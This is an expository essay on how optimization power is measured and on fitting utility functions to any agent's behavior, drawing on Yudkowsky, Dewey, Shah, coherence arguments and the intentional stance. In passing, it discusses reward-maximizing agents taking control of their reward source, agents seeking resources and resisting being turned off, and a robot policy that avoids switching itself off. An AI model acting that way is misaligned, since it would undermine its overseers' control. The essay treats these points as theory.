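If we know that the draw was fair, most of these measures improve on the ranking measure by scoring it zero, as the last column shows. They do so even when the observer chose the utility function after seeing the ticket, because a fair draw doesn't raise the expected value of any utility function. As with the coin flips, this depends on knowing Q, and an observer who estimates Q from a single draw gets the scores in the middle column.

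Repeated draws would reveal Q, but not whether anyone wanted ticket 5. Suppose one drum always delivers ticket 5 because its owner rigged it, and another always does because a bent piece of metal blocks the other tickets. P, Q and the indicator function are the same for both drums, so they score the same on every measure in the table, even though the first drum's owner pursued ticket 5 and an observer fitted that goal to the second drum.

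Using amounts of utility can therefore help distinguish control from chance, but none of these measures can distinguish a fitted target from a pursued one. The two drums differ in how they came to deliver ticket 5, and none of the formulas has an input for that difference. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more broadly that every system with inputs and outputs can be explained as pursuing some goal, and that we therefore need a further principle to decide which of those goals are meaningful.

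## A ball in a bowl: how the outcome space and baseline fix the score

A coin toss or lottery has a standard list of possible outcomes and a probability for each, but physical motion does not. Suppose someone releases a ball near the rim of a bowl one meter wide, and it rolls back and forth through the center until friction stops it. An observer records the path and writes down its indicator utility function. The path is uniquely optimal under that function, and its score is −log₂ P(h\*). But P(h\*) is undefined until the observer decides how finely to record the path, which other paths were possible, and what probability to assign each path. The same roll can score anything from zero to infinity, depending on these decisions.

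### An exact path scores infinitely many bits

Because the ball's position varies continuously, any exact position has probability zero and an infinite fitted score, and so does any exact path.

The actual path would score infinity even without the indicator function's sudden jump from 0 to 1. Suppose the observer instead uses minus the distance from the actual path, so that closer paths rank higher. For a single position, let the ball be 30 cm from the left rim, with a uniform baseline across the bowl. A ball 1 mm away from that point would score about 9 bits, because the positions at least as close fill a strip 2 mm wide. But the actual position is still the only one with the highest value, so it has probability zero and scores infinity.

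The observer could instead assign a utility of 1 to every position within 1 mm of the actual one, which gives a score of 9 bits. A tolerance of 0.1 mm gives 12.3 bits. The score is now finite, but it depends on the tolerance the observer picked.

Replacing probability with probability density doesn't help either. A uniform density across the one-meter bowl is 1 per meter, so the score is −log₂ 1 = 0 bits. In millimeters, the density is 1/1,000 and the score is about 10 bits. In a bowl half a meter wide, the density is 2 per meter and the score is −1 bit. Averaging the score gives the "differential entropy", which has the same defects. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022) discusses the usual fix, relative entropy. This requires choosing an underlying *measure*, a rule that assigns a size to each region of the space, and the post points out that systems in general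 have no canonical notion of size.

Suppose the possible states are the numbers from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and lower is better. Yudkowsky's formula uses the probability of doing at least as well as the actual result. For a result of 0.25, that probability is 1/4, so the score is 2 bits. Only a result of exactly 0 scores infinity, and Altair has defended that score on the grounds that the result would be infinitely surprising.

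This is a good defense of an ordering that doesn't depend on the outcome. With such an ordering, the probability of an infinite score under the baseline is zero, as the 2⁻ᵏ bound implies. But if the observer ranks positions by their distance from where the ball ended up, every run scores infinity, even one in which a random number generator decides where the ball stops, so the score cannot indicate surprise. Altair treats targets chosen afterward as a separate problem.

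### Resolution and the laws of motion

Real recordings have limited resolution. Suppose the observer films the ball and, in each of 100 frames, reads its position along a line across the bowl to the nearest millimeter. Each reading has 1,000 possible values. If the values are equally likely under the baseline and the readings are independent, each reading adds log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits, to the score, and the whole record scores about 997 bits. The ball rolls the same way in every row of the table below.

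| Histories in the baseline, all equally likely | Number of histories | Fitted score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 independent readings to 1 mm | 1,000¹⁰⁰ | 997 bits |
| 100 independent readings to 0.1 mm | 10,000¹⁰⁰ | 1,329 bits |
| 200 independent readings to 1 mm | 1,000²⁰⁰ | 1,993 bits |
| 100 independent readings to 1 mm, anywhere across a 10 m room | 10,000¹⁰⁰ | 1,329 bits |
| Lawful paths from 1,000 starting positions and 1,000 starting speeds | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits |
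| The lawful path from one known start | 1 | 0 bits |

A sharper camera adds 332 bits, and so does a baseline that lets the ball be anywhere in the room. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* objected to this sensitivity in search problems. Compressing the human genome is probably no harder when the search space includes all programs up to ten gigabytes instead of one, yet the larger space changes the number of bits. Many search spaces have no upper limit, so they have no uniform baseline. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, another commenter imagined a list of outcomes that starts with "the laws of physics continue unbroken" and then adds "a zillion ways to break the laws of physics". Anything that ranks the first outcome highest would then seem to be a superb optimizer.

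Independent readings add implausible outcomes, such as a ball at the left rim in one frame and at the right rim in the next. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* similarly constructs its space of histories by combining every possible state at one moment with every possible state at the next. The post notes that most of these histories are implausible and suggests removing them or conditioning on the plausible ones.

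For the ball, the laws of motion determine which histories to remove. Its position and speed in the first frame fix its position in the other 99. With 1,000 possible values for each, the laws allow a million paths, and if every path leaves a different record, the actual one scores 19.9 bits. Filming at twice the rate no longer changes the score. Measuring the initial position and speed ten times as finely adds 6.6 bits, far less than the 332 that a sharper camera added before.

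If the observer also knows the starting position and speed, only one path is possible, so it has probability 1 and scores 0 bits, like the road with no junctions.

Another commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* asked whether the principle of least action is "infinitely 'intelligent'" by Yudkowsky's definition. The *action* of a path is the ball's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over time. Over a short enough stretch of a frictionless roll, the ball's path has less action than any other path between the same two points in the same time. Someone could rank paths by action, lowest first, before the ball moves. If the baseline spreads probability over all continuous paths and gives each single path probability zero, the ball scores infinity on every roll, even though nobody fitted the ranking to the outcome.

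The infinite score doesn't contradict the 2⁻ᵏ bound, which applies only when the outcomes follow the baseline. The score is evidence against the baseline, since a ball's path isn't drawn at random, but it isn't evidence that the ball did anything beyond what mechanics predicts. If the baseline includes only the paths that mechanics allows between those two points in that time, it contains just one path, and the score is 0.

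A deterministic process can still score highly. Yudkowsky discussed a program that plays provably correct checkers from the standard starting position. He considered it the most powerful possible optimizer for that task, and thought it irrelevant that the program was deterministic. Its results would be very improbable against a baseline of random legal moves. It would score 0 only if the baseline already included the program and its opponent's moves.

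The bowl itself can get a score in the same way. Altair imagines probes that land on a cloud-covered planet and roll to the bottoms of craters. Anyone who knows about the craters will expect this, so it is surprising only compared with other landscapes the planet might have had. Suppose the baseline for the bowl is a flat table, one meter wide, on which the ball is equally likely to stop at any millimeter across the width. If lower positions in the bowl are better, a bowl that brings the ball to the central millimeter scores about 10 bits. An observer could easily have chosen this ordering in advance.

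### Equally likely distances, heights or areas

"Equally likely" can mean different things even when the observer has fixed the range and the resolution. Let x be the ball's distance from the center as a fraction of the distance to the rim, and let the target be the outer region from x = 0.9 to x = 1.0. If x is uniform, the region has probability 0.1 and scores 3.3 bits. If x² is uniform, the region has probability 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and scores 2.4 bits.

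Both baselines are reasonable. In a bowl with a parabolic cross-section, height above the bottom is proportional to x². Someone who measures the ball's height and treats all heights as equally likely therefore gets 2.4 bits, as does someone who looks down from above and treats equal areas as equally likely.

Futility Closet's *Bertrand's Paradox* (2017) quotes in translation a puzzle that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. A number chosen at random between 0 and 100 seems to have a 1/2 chance of exceeding 50. Its square lies between 0 and 10,000 and seems to have a 3/4 chance of exceeding 2,500. These are the same event, yet the event scores 1 bit under the first calculation and 0.4 bits under the second.

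As Altair points out, changing the variable doesn't change the score if each set of outcomes keeps its probability. If x is uniform, the outer region still has probability 0.1 when we describe it as the values of x² between 0.81 and 1. The score changes only if someone then spreads probability evenly over x² instead.

The trouble comes from the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no reason to favor any of them. In *Problems for Probability*, Norton considers fixing this by dividing the outcomes as finely as possible and treating the smallest parts as equally likely. This works for coin flips, where the exact sequences are the smallest parts. But an interval of positions has no smallest parts, because we can always divide it again.

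*The Principles of Probability* (2025) has a more extreme result for Bertrand's best-known problem, which is to find the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. Bertrand gave three answers, 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4, which correspond to scores of 1.6, 1 and 2 bits. Indifference requires only that the distribution of chords stay the same when the circle rotates. For every number p from 0 to 1, some distribution that meets this requirement gives the answer p, so indifference alone allows any score from zero to infinity.

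Norton contrasts these puzzles with coins and dice, whose physical construction gives us a reason to consider the outcomes equally likely. The bowl also has a physical mechanism that can supply a baseline. If a ball rolls from rim to rim through the center of a shallow parabolic bowl, with negligible friction, it spends about 29% of its time in the outer region because it slows down as it climbs. For someone who looks at a random moment, the region therefore scores 1.8 bits. But this baseline assumes the bowl and the rolling ball, so it can't measure what the bowl contributes.

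Norton thinks we shouldn't use probabilities at all when we know nothing about the mechanism. If we know nothing about two coins on display, we have no more reason to expect "exactly one head" than "heads, then tails", even though the first also includes "tails, then heads". Giving both the same support violates the addition rule for probabilities. If Norton is right, an observer who knows nothing about the ball has no baseline, so Yudkowsky's formula gives no score.

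### Grouping outcomes

An observer can also lower the resolution on purpose by *coarse-graining*, which means grouping detailed outcomes and treating each group as one outcome. If we group the sequences of thirty coin flips by their number of heads, 31 outcomes remain. An indicator function for "15 heads" scores 2.8 bits, because 155,117,520 of the 2³⁰ sequences have 15 heads. The group "30 heads" contains a single sequence, so it still scores 30 bits.

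Grouping sequences restores the difference in score between typical and rare results because the groups have different sizes. A group with W members scores 30 − log₂ W bits. Exact sequences all have W = 1, so each scores 30. Statistical mechanics uses the same logarithm to calculate the entropy of a coarse description from the number of detailed arrangements that fit it.

Choosing the target afterward still raises the score, but by much less. If an observer always fits the indicator function to the number of heads that came up, a fair coin averages 3.5 bits instead of 30. The observer has only 31 functions to choose from, so we can correct for the choice by subtracting log₂ 31, or about 5 bits. This removes the whole score for 15 heads but leaves 25 bits for 30 heads.

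This correction assumes that the observer would have counted heads whatever happened. Suppose the observer instead groups the sequences by how many flips match the sequence that actually came up. There are still 31 groups of the same sizes, but the actual sequence is alone in the group "30 matches" and scores 30 bits. If 15 of its flips were heads, a run of thirty heads would match it in 15 places and belong to the largest group. The observer can therefore fit the groups to the outcome instead of fitting the utility function to it.

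Physicists and philosophers were arguing about who chooses the groups long before anyone applied them to optimization. Josiah Willard Gibbs compared coarse-graining to watching a drop of ink spread through water. From a distance the whole glass looks pale blue, but under a microscope the ink is still in thin threads and fills no more volume than before. Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, quotes the philosopher Michael Redhead calling coarse-graining "one of the most deceitful artifices I have ever come across". Critics often complain that the groups reflect the limits of human measurement. Grünbaum (1973), in *Is the coarse-grained entropy of classical statistical mechanics an anthropomorphism?*, argued that the resulting entropy can still have a realist interpretation.

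Robertson blames the complaint on a poor justification for coarse-graining, that our instruments are imprecise. Her alternative relies partly on *autonomy*. A coarse description is autonomous if we can predict how it will change from the description alone, using a rule that stays the same over time. For example, we can predict the ball's path from its position and speed without knowing how its molecules are arranged.

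Autonomy is a better reason for choosing a grouping, but it doesn't always exclude a fitted one. For a fair coin, the number of heads so far is autonomous because each flip adds one with probability 1/2, and the number of matches with the fitted sequence follows the same rule. If the coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, the chance of another head is always 0.9, but the chance of another match is 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the next flip in the fitted sequence. Autonomy is therefore a reason to count heads rather than matches for the biased coin, but not for the fair one.

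Yudkowsky used preferences to group outcomes. He imagined a switch whose unknown setting will determine whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing the switch to the right setting gains one bit, but the second law of thermodynamics requires at least one bit of entropy to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. People care about the switch and not about the photon. Yudkowsky argued that the second law would make optimization impossible if preferences did not separate what matters from everything else in this way. An indicator function for an exact history makes no such separation, because it gives a different path for the photon the same low score as the destruction of the world. This does not settle whether an agent may have such fine-grained preferences.

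### A baseline in the world or in the observer's mind

The ball's score fell from 997 bits to 0 as the observer learned more about its motion. In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected to this feature of the measure because it seemed to imply that learning how an agent works makes its results objectively less optimized, or that an optimization algorithm stops being one for the programmer who wrote it and knows where it will end up.

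A reply in the same discussion held that Yudkowsky always meant the measure to be conditional on a prior. On this reading, the score is how surprising the outcome would be to someone who assumed no optimizer was present, whether or not anyone believes that. Learning about the optimizer makes the outcome less surprising to the learner but doesn't change the score. Baker answered that if you know everything, nothing will ever be an optimizer. Someone then compared the score to length, which measures how much of an object there is without defining what an object is. Another commenter rejected the comparison because length seems to be a property of the object itself, whereas a probability is part of someone's model of the world.

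In one example from the discussion, someone builds a robot to tidy a room and thinks the probability that the room would be tidy without it is only 1/2,048. The robot tidies the room and scores 11 bits. Learning exactly how the robot works doesn't lower this score, because the baseline describes the room without the robot. Becoming more confident that the room would otherwise stay untidy raises the score.

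Knowledge therefore doesn't always reduce the score to zero, but the 11 bits still depend on the builder's uncertainty about how the room would turn out without the robot. If the laws are deterministic and the builder knows everything about the room without the robot, the probability that it would be tidy is either 0 or 1. A robot that leaves the room tidy then scores infinity or 0, respectively. Any score in between requires some uncertainty about what would happen without the robot or some randomness in the world.

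*Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* accepts that baselines are subjective. Only one history will happen, and on the post's view the others are possibilities only for someone who doesn't know which. The post still finds the same difficulty as in the airport example. An observer who knows the optimizer is there expects it to succeed, so the target is no longer small. A commenter suggested using the probabilities that would hold without the agent. The reply was that these can be hard to specify, but that this is easier when the observer is unsure whether an agent is present, because the observer then already has probabilities conditional on there being no agent.

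The reply to Baker is right about the definition, but this means a score describes the ball only together with a baseline. One commenter argued that choosing the baseline is "the entire problem". A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and a baseline that correctly reflected this would already contain most of the information about difficulty that the measure was supposed to provide.

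A defender of the measure proposed replacing imagined worlds with a controlled experiment. The experimenter sets up the messy room and records what happens with the robot, then sets up the same room again and records what happens without it. This would replace the observer's beliefs with measured frequencies. But the experimenter still has to choose the control. To test the bowl, we could release the ball on a flat table, on a mound or in a bowl of another shape, and each would give a different baseline.

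Experiments can also verify only modest scores. Measuring a probability of 1/2,048 takes thousands of control runs. We would need around 2⁹⁹⁷ runs, or about 10³⁰⁰, to expect to see the 997-bit path once. A score that high has to come from assuming that the 100 readings are independent, and a film of any rolling ball shows that they are not.

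## A twitching robot: from one history to a whole policy

Unlike a ball rolling in a bowl, an agent can respond to what happens, and the record of one run contains only its responses to the events of that run. Suppose a robot lies on the floor and twitches. An indicator function fitted to a film of the robot assigns one only to those exact twitches in those exact surroundings. If someone had made a noise during the filming, the history would have been different, and the function would have assigned it zero whatever the robot did next. To cover such cases, we have to fit the function to the robot's whole policy, including how it would have responded to the noise.

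### Dewey's proof

In an early draft of *Learning what to value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proved that such a function exists for every agent. The draft uses y for actions and x for observations, so yx<ₖ stands for everything the agent has done and observed before step k. An agent A is a rule that turns this past into the next action:

yₖ = A(yx<ₖ)

An *O-maximizer*, short for observation-utility maximizer, assigns a utility to each complete history of actions and observations and picks whichever action has the highest expected utility. To imitate A, Dewey gives it this utility function:

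U(history) = 1 if yₙ = A(yx<ₙ) at every step n, and U(history) = 0 otherwise.

If the maximizer has copied A so far, it can guarantee a utility of 1 by continuing to copy A, whatever it observes. Any action that differs from A's guarantees a utility of 0. The maximizer therefore always does what A would do. It doesn't need accurate beliefs about the world, because no observation can change the value of copying A.

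Dewey wanted to know whether all utility maximizers behave alike in some respect. The draft argues that very intelligent agents that maximize a reward signal behave alike in this way, because they will try to take control of whatever sends the reward. The proof rules out a similar result for utility maximizers, since "any agents can be written in O-maximizer form".

In an online newsgroup discussion of the draft (Welch and Tyler 2011), Curt Welch objected that any working O-maximizer would be a reward maximizer too. Dewey answered critics that a reward comes from the environment as part of what the agent observes, whereas an O-maximizer applies its own function to possible futures. The proof depends on this difference because we can choose any utility function we like but can't choose what the environment sends.

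### Three moves, seven decisions

A policy contains much more than a history, as a small example shows. A robot makes three moves, and at each one it either twitches or stays still. After each of the first two moves, it hears either silence or a noise, with equal probability. Its policy needs one instruction for the first move, two for the second (one for each sound), and four for the third (one for each sequence of two sounds). That makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 decision points, so there are 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies (policies that always give the same action after the same past).

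Suppose the robot twitches, hears silence, twitches, hears silence and twitches again. A robot that acted at random would take the same three actions with probability 1/8, so the actions score 3 bits. If the baseline is instead a random choice among the 128 policies, the robot's policy scores 7 bits.

The run used only three of the policy's seven instructions. The other four could have been anything, so 2⁴ = 16 policies would have produced the same record. One of them always twitches, and another twitches after silence but freezes after a noise.

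An indicator function for the exact history gives all 16 of these policies the same expected utility, 1/4, which is the chance of hearing silence twice. The actual history is the only optimal one, but the policy that produced it ties with 15 others.

Dewey's function for the robot that always twitches gives a utility of 1 to four histories, one for each pair of sounds. That robot is certain to get a utility of 1. The robot that freezes after a noise gets 1 only if it hears no noise, so its expected utility is 1/4, and none of the other 127 policies does better than 3/4. Always twitching is now the only optimal policy, provided that every pair of sounds can occur. In a room that is always silent, the robot never uses the other four instructions, so the 16 policies tie again.

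| What the utility function singles out | Alternatives, all equally likely | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The exact history, including the sounds | 1 of 32 histories | 5 bits |
| Every history in which the robot follows its policy | 4 of 32 histories | 3 bits |
| The policy itself | 1 of 128 policies | 7 bits |

Two of the five bits in the top row come from the sounds, which the robot did not choose. Dewey's function leaves them out because it accepts any sounds.

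To fit a function to the policy, an observer needs to know all seven instructions, but one film shows only three of them. The observer could read the robot's program or restart the robot until every pair of sounds has come up, which takes about eight runs on average. An observer who has seen only the silent run can still guess that the robot always twitches and write down Dewey's function for that policy. Unlike a function refitted after every run, this one can turn out to be wrong, because if the robot freezes at the next noise, it assigns zero utility to that history.

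The gap between the two scores grows quickly with the number of moves. With 20 moves, one run's actions score 20 bits, while the whole policy scores 1,048,575 bits, one for each of its 2²⁰ − 1 decision points. A robot that always twitches gets the higher score even though "always twitch" fully describes its policy.

### Utility at every step

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the construction widely known in 2018 with a version that awards utility at each step:

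U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

Here h is the past up to that step, and the agent's total is the sum over all steps. In the three-move example, the robot that always twitches gets 3 from the function for its own policy, and the robot that freezes after a noise averages 2 from the same function. The freezing robot did much worse under Dewey's function because one wrong move there loses all the utility, whereas Shah's function still rewards every later twitch.

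Shah's function must therefore specify what the policy would do even after a robot departs from it. If we include pasts with such departures, the example has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 decision points and 2²¹, or 2,097,152, policies. A random choice among these gives a score of 21 bits instead of 7, although the 14 extra instructions never affect a robot that follows its policy.

Rewarding each step also causes trouble when the robot can affect how long the history lasts. Suppose a robot's policy is to twitch twice and switch itself off at step 3, but to keep twitching if it is still running at step 4. Following the policy earns 3. A robot that twitches at step 3 instead, and keeps twitching through step 10, earns 2 for the first two steps, 0 for step 3 and 7 for the rest, for a total of 9. A different policy therefore scores higher under the function fitted to the original one.

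A researcher who had worked on *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), the paper Shah had cited for the construction, pointed out this problem in a comment. The paper's version rewards the agent every few steps only if its history belongs to a chosen set H. An agent that departs from H once gets no later reward, so the robot that refuses to switch off would get 2 instead of 9. Shah replied that the essay had assumed histories that never end, and that either version works for those. This is right if later steps count for less than earlier ones, but if all steps count equally, every policy with only finitely many departures has the same infinite total.

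*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) avoids the problem by using penalties. Its proof covers policies that depend only on the current state. The agent gets 0 for any action the given policy might take in that state and −1 for any other. The policy always gets a total of 0, which is the maximum, so prolonging the history gains nothing. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one under this reward.

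*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* uses H constructively, as the set of histories in which an AI system behaves as its user intends. According to the paper, if H is not empty, some reward function makes every optimal policy stay in H with probability 1. The three-move example shows that H also has to be large enough. If H contained only the run with two silences, no policy could guarantee staying in it, because there might be a noise. For at least one policy, H must include every history that could result from following it. Even when a suitable reward function exists, according to the paper, a system in practice also has to be able to represent it and learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

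### Robots, bottle caps and consequences

Shah's robot "just" twitches, without calculating utilities. A commenter suggested that such a robot might still be dangerous, because it couldn't twitch if it broke down and so might try to control resources. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent trying to twitch as much as possible would be a threat, but this robot isn't trying to do that. If it breaks down, we can say that it was maximizing a function that assigned utility 1 to its breaking at exactly that moment.

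That answer replaces the robot's actions with whatever happened to it. Fernandez's comment on Shah's essay applies the same idea to every object in the universe, since each object perfectly maximizes the indicator function for the actual consequences of its behavior.

This function doesn't require a list of actions or a policy, so it works for a bottle cap as well as for a robot. But it contains less information than Dewey's or Shah's. Someone who knows only that a bottle cap stayed on can't tell from the function whether it would have stayed on under twice the pressure.

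A robot also has different incentives under a function of consequences than under a function of actions. In the three-move example, the best robot averages only 1/4 under the indicator function for the run with two silences, because the sounds are random. A robot that could silence the room would get 1. Under Dewey's function, the robot that always twitches already gets 1, so it has nothing to gain from controlling the sounds.

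Fernandez makes a similar point with a thought experiment. Suppose someone is given the twitching robot's utility function as a goal, written as an extremely specific description of the world that doesn't mention the robot's twitches. They would want more computing power, an accurate model of their surroundings and protection against being turned off too early. The robot seeks none of these, yet it produces the one outcome with utility 1. The function fits the robot perfectly but would poorly predict what another agent with the same function would do.

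### A label attached afterward

One critic of Dewey's proof named its utility function after the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. On this view, the O-maximizer runs a copy of the original agent A to find out what A would do, labels that action "utility 1" and then performs it. The label doesn't affect which action the maximizer chooses, and without the copy of A it could not choose at all.

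A defender replied that the labeling is necessary for the proof. An O-maximizer assigns utilities to its possible actions and takes the one with the highest utility, as this machine does. It doesn't matter that the machine contains a copy of A, as long as it behaves as A would in the same environment. The defender thought this was a good answer to people who deny that humans have utility functions, because the proof gives a utility function to any agent whose behavior a computer could reproduce.

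They were arguing about different claims. The proof shows that some utility function *represents* A's behavior, and the critic's description of the machine doesn't refute that. But the critic was right that the proof doesn't show that A uses a utility function to decide, or that one helps anyone understand A.

The critic also complained that such a function "can only be calculated" in hindsight and is useless for prediction. That is true of an indicator function for a single realized history, but not quite true of Dewey's function, which anyone who has A can compute for every possible history before the agent acts. The predictions then come from A, though, and we could make them without mentioning utility. Fernandez makes the same complaint about the twitching robot's function and compares using it to explaining an event by saying that a witch did it.

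### What follows for goals

Shah used the construction to criticize an argument about advanced AI. *Coherence arguments* hold that unless an agent's choices maximize expected utility, it can be led to give up things it values for no gain. Some people inferred that a superintelligent AI system would maximize expected utility and therefore be *goal-directed*, meaning roughly that its behavior would seem aimed at particular results. Shah pointed out that the twitching robot also maximizes expected utility and can't be exploited in any obvious way, yet doesn't seem to have a goal. To conclude that an intelligent system will pursue goals, we need another premise, perhaps about what people want to build.

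The best-known theorem behind these arguments, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns choices among gambles. Shah noted that most of its conditions have nothing to apply to when each policy leads to one known history. The only remaining requirement is a consistent ranking of histories, and we can always choose a ranking that puts the actual history at the top.

Shah also considered the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. Suppose a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and someone accidentally gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs a toe. Maximizing this slightly wrong function won't cause a catastrophe. The fear is justified for a special kind of utility function, one that gets an important concept wrong.

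Daniel Filan and Vanessa Kosoy, two researchers who reviewed the essay, accepted the construction. Filan considered the main claim proved and valued it because it limits which arguments for worrying about goal-directed AI are valid. But Filan had a reservation about the term "coherence arguments", which can also cover the argument that an agent shouldn't give away limitless money for nothing. An agent that refuses to do that seems to have some kind of goal. Shah suggested that "coherence theorems" might be clearer.

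Kosoy agreed that "maximizes expected utility" is a vacuous description without further constraints, but thought Shah had refuted a claim that Yudkowsky never made. Kosoy read Yudkowsky as arguing the converse, that if an agent is goal-directed, then expected utility is the right way to model it. The twitching robot is not a counterexample to that. Kosoy concluded that researchers should look for better assumptions for studying goal-directed agents, and doubted that we could do without such agents. Shah replied that many readers had come to believe the refuted claim, whether or not anyone had intended it.

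Yudkowsky later wrote that the objection missed how the argument works in practice. He argued that we shouldn't expect trained AI systems to have preferences for arbitrary histories, because training that grades a system on later outcomes would eliminate them. Another commenter replied that this adds the premise that the system cares about outcomes, and that Shah had claimed only that the argument needs such a premise. The premise may well be true, but it depends on how people train AI systems and doesn't follow from the theorems.

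Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) also set out to argue against Shah. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, grants that any history is consistent with some utility function, but focuses on which utility functions an agent is likely to end up with as it becomes more coherent. Suppose a creature is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. If it becomes more consistent, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting the exact sequence of purchases it happens to make, as a utility function like the twitching robot's would require. AI Impacts expects the same of AI systems that start out caring about ordinary things such as money or clicks, though it says the pressure toward coherence may be too weak to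 matter much.

Shah accepted that the argument works if we assume that an agent cares about things and that those things are probably simple. But in Shah's view, to assume this is already to assume that the agent is goal-directed.

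## A robot that acts at random: where the construction stops working

Dewey's and Shah's functions work for policies that always give the same action after the same past. Suppose a robot comes to three forks in a row and tosses a fair coin at each to choose left or right. It happens to go left, right, left. As with the thirty coin flips, this history is uniquely optimal under its own indicator function. The robot's policy isn't, because it had only a 1/8 chance of producing the history, while the fixed policy "left, right, left" produces it every time. No other utility function makes the coin-tossing policy uniquely optimal either.

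### Success at least once

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves the general result that a policy is deterministic if and only if some environment with a goal makes it uniquely optimal. The "intentional stance" is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining a system's behavior as if it had beliefs and goals.

In this setting, the policy produces an action and the environment produces a sensor reading simultaneously at each step. Each may depend on everything that happened earlier and may involve chance. The environment also produces a signal, "success" or "nothing", which the robot never sees. The goal is to get at least one success, so a policy's value is the probability that this ever happens.

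Such an environment represents both beliefs and a goal. It only has to be one in which the robot's behavior would make sense, even if it doesn't resemble the robot's real surroundings, so an observer can invent the environment as well as the goal.

McGregor and colleagues make a given deterministic policy uniquely optimal by building a testing environment for it, in which the sensor readings are random. As long as the robot follows the policy, each step has a 3/4 chance of success. If the robot ever departs from the policy, it enters the "doom" environment, where it never succeeds.

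Suppose the given policy is "always go left" and the sensor reports silence or a noise with equal probability. A robot that follows the policy has succeeded with probability 3/4 after one step and 15/16 after two, and its chance of eventual success is 1. Other robots do worse:

- A robot that goes right at the first fork succeeds with probability 3/4. It still gets the first step's chance, because the first signal comes at the same moment as the first move.
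- A robot that goes right at the second fork, but only if it has heard a noise, succeeds with probability 31/32. It fails only if the first step brings a noise and no success (probability 1/8) and the second step brings no success either (1/4).
- A robot that tosses a fair coin at every fork succeeds with probability 6/7.

The construction needs both kinds of chance. If success were certain at the first step, the robot's later actions wouldn't matter, so many policies would tie. If the noise never came, robots that differ only in their response to a noise would tie, as they did in the silent room. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of 3/4.

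### Why randomizing can at most tie

The same method fails for the coin tosser. If we send a robot to doom for doing anything the coin tosser would never do, then neither left nor right leads there, and every sequence of turns succeeds. The other half of the theorem shows that no cleverer environment exists:

1. Find a point where the robot randomizes, such as a fork where it goes left with probability p.
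2. Define two new policies. One always goes left at that point and the other always goes right. Everywhere else, both behave as the original does.
3. The original's chance of success is p times the first new policy's chance plus 1 − p times the second's.
4. An average can't be higher than both of the numbers it averages. At least one of the new policies therefore does as well as the original or better, so the original isn't uniquely optimal.

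McGregor and colleagues also show that for any policy, some deterministic policy does at least as well in the same environment. Expected utility averages in the same way as the chance of success, so the proof also covers utility functions over histories. But it assumes that the environment responds to what the robot does and not to the probabilities behind its actions. The proof would not apply, for example, if someone opened the robot and rewarded it for containing a fair coin.

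Suppose a robot tosses a fair coin to choose between left and right at a single fork. If left leads to success with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.5, the robot succeeds with probability 0.7, so always going left would be better. Tossing the coin is optimal only if the two probabilities are equal, but then always going left is also optimal, and so is going left 90% of the time.

The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025), calls the theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognize agents by their behavior. Even a robot whose steering has jammed to the left meets the theorem's condition for behaving optimally with respect to some goal, while a person who sometimes decides by tossing a coin does not. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework provides no way to tell which attributions are better than others. They doubt it is often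 useful to explain a real agent's behavior by attributing to it the belief that it must act exactly as it does or lose all hope of success.

### Goals for which everything ties

Some goals do make the coin tosser optimal, but they make other policies optimal too. In the doom environment, for example, every policy has zero chance of success, so every policy is optimal.

The same trivial answer appears in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the problem of inferring from an agent's behavior which reward function it is optimizing. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the main difficulty as "degeneracy", meaning that many reward functions make the observed policy optimal. One of them is always the function that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal for it (*Learning from humans*, The Gradient).

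Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. For a robot that always goes left, this rule excludes the zero function. If rewards may depend on actions, however, it doesn't exclude a function like Shah's, which separates the policy from the others very sharply. The rule achieves little for the coin tosser, because any reward function that makes the coin tosser optimal must assign left and right equal value. Such a function can at best separate tossing a coin from a third option, such as stopping at the fork.

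A random policy can be uniquely optimal if the agent earns a bonus for being unpredictable. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies problems that add the entropy of the agent's choices to its reward. Suppose left and right are worth the same and the bonus is one unit per bit of entropy. A robot that chooses by a fair coin toss earns a bonus of 1, one that goes left 90% of the time earns 0.47, and one that always goes left earns nothing.

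With this bonus, we can fit a reward function to any random policy. Let P be the policy's probability for each action, and let the reward for taking that action be log₂ P. If a robot uses probabilities Q instead, its average reward plus its bonus is −D(Q‖P), where D is the relative entropy. This is zero when Q = P and negative otherwise, so the original policy is uniquely optimal. But the bonus isn't part of a utility function over histories, because it depends on how likely the robot was to go right, and a record of the robot going left doesn't include that probability.

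### A driver without memory

The theorem compares a policy with all other policies. If an agent is limited, it may be fairer to compare its policy only with others it could follow, and randomizing can then be uniquely optimal.

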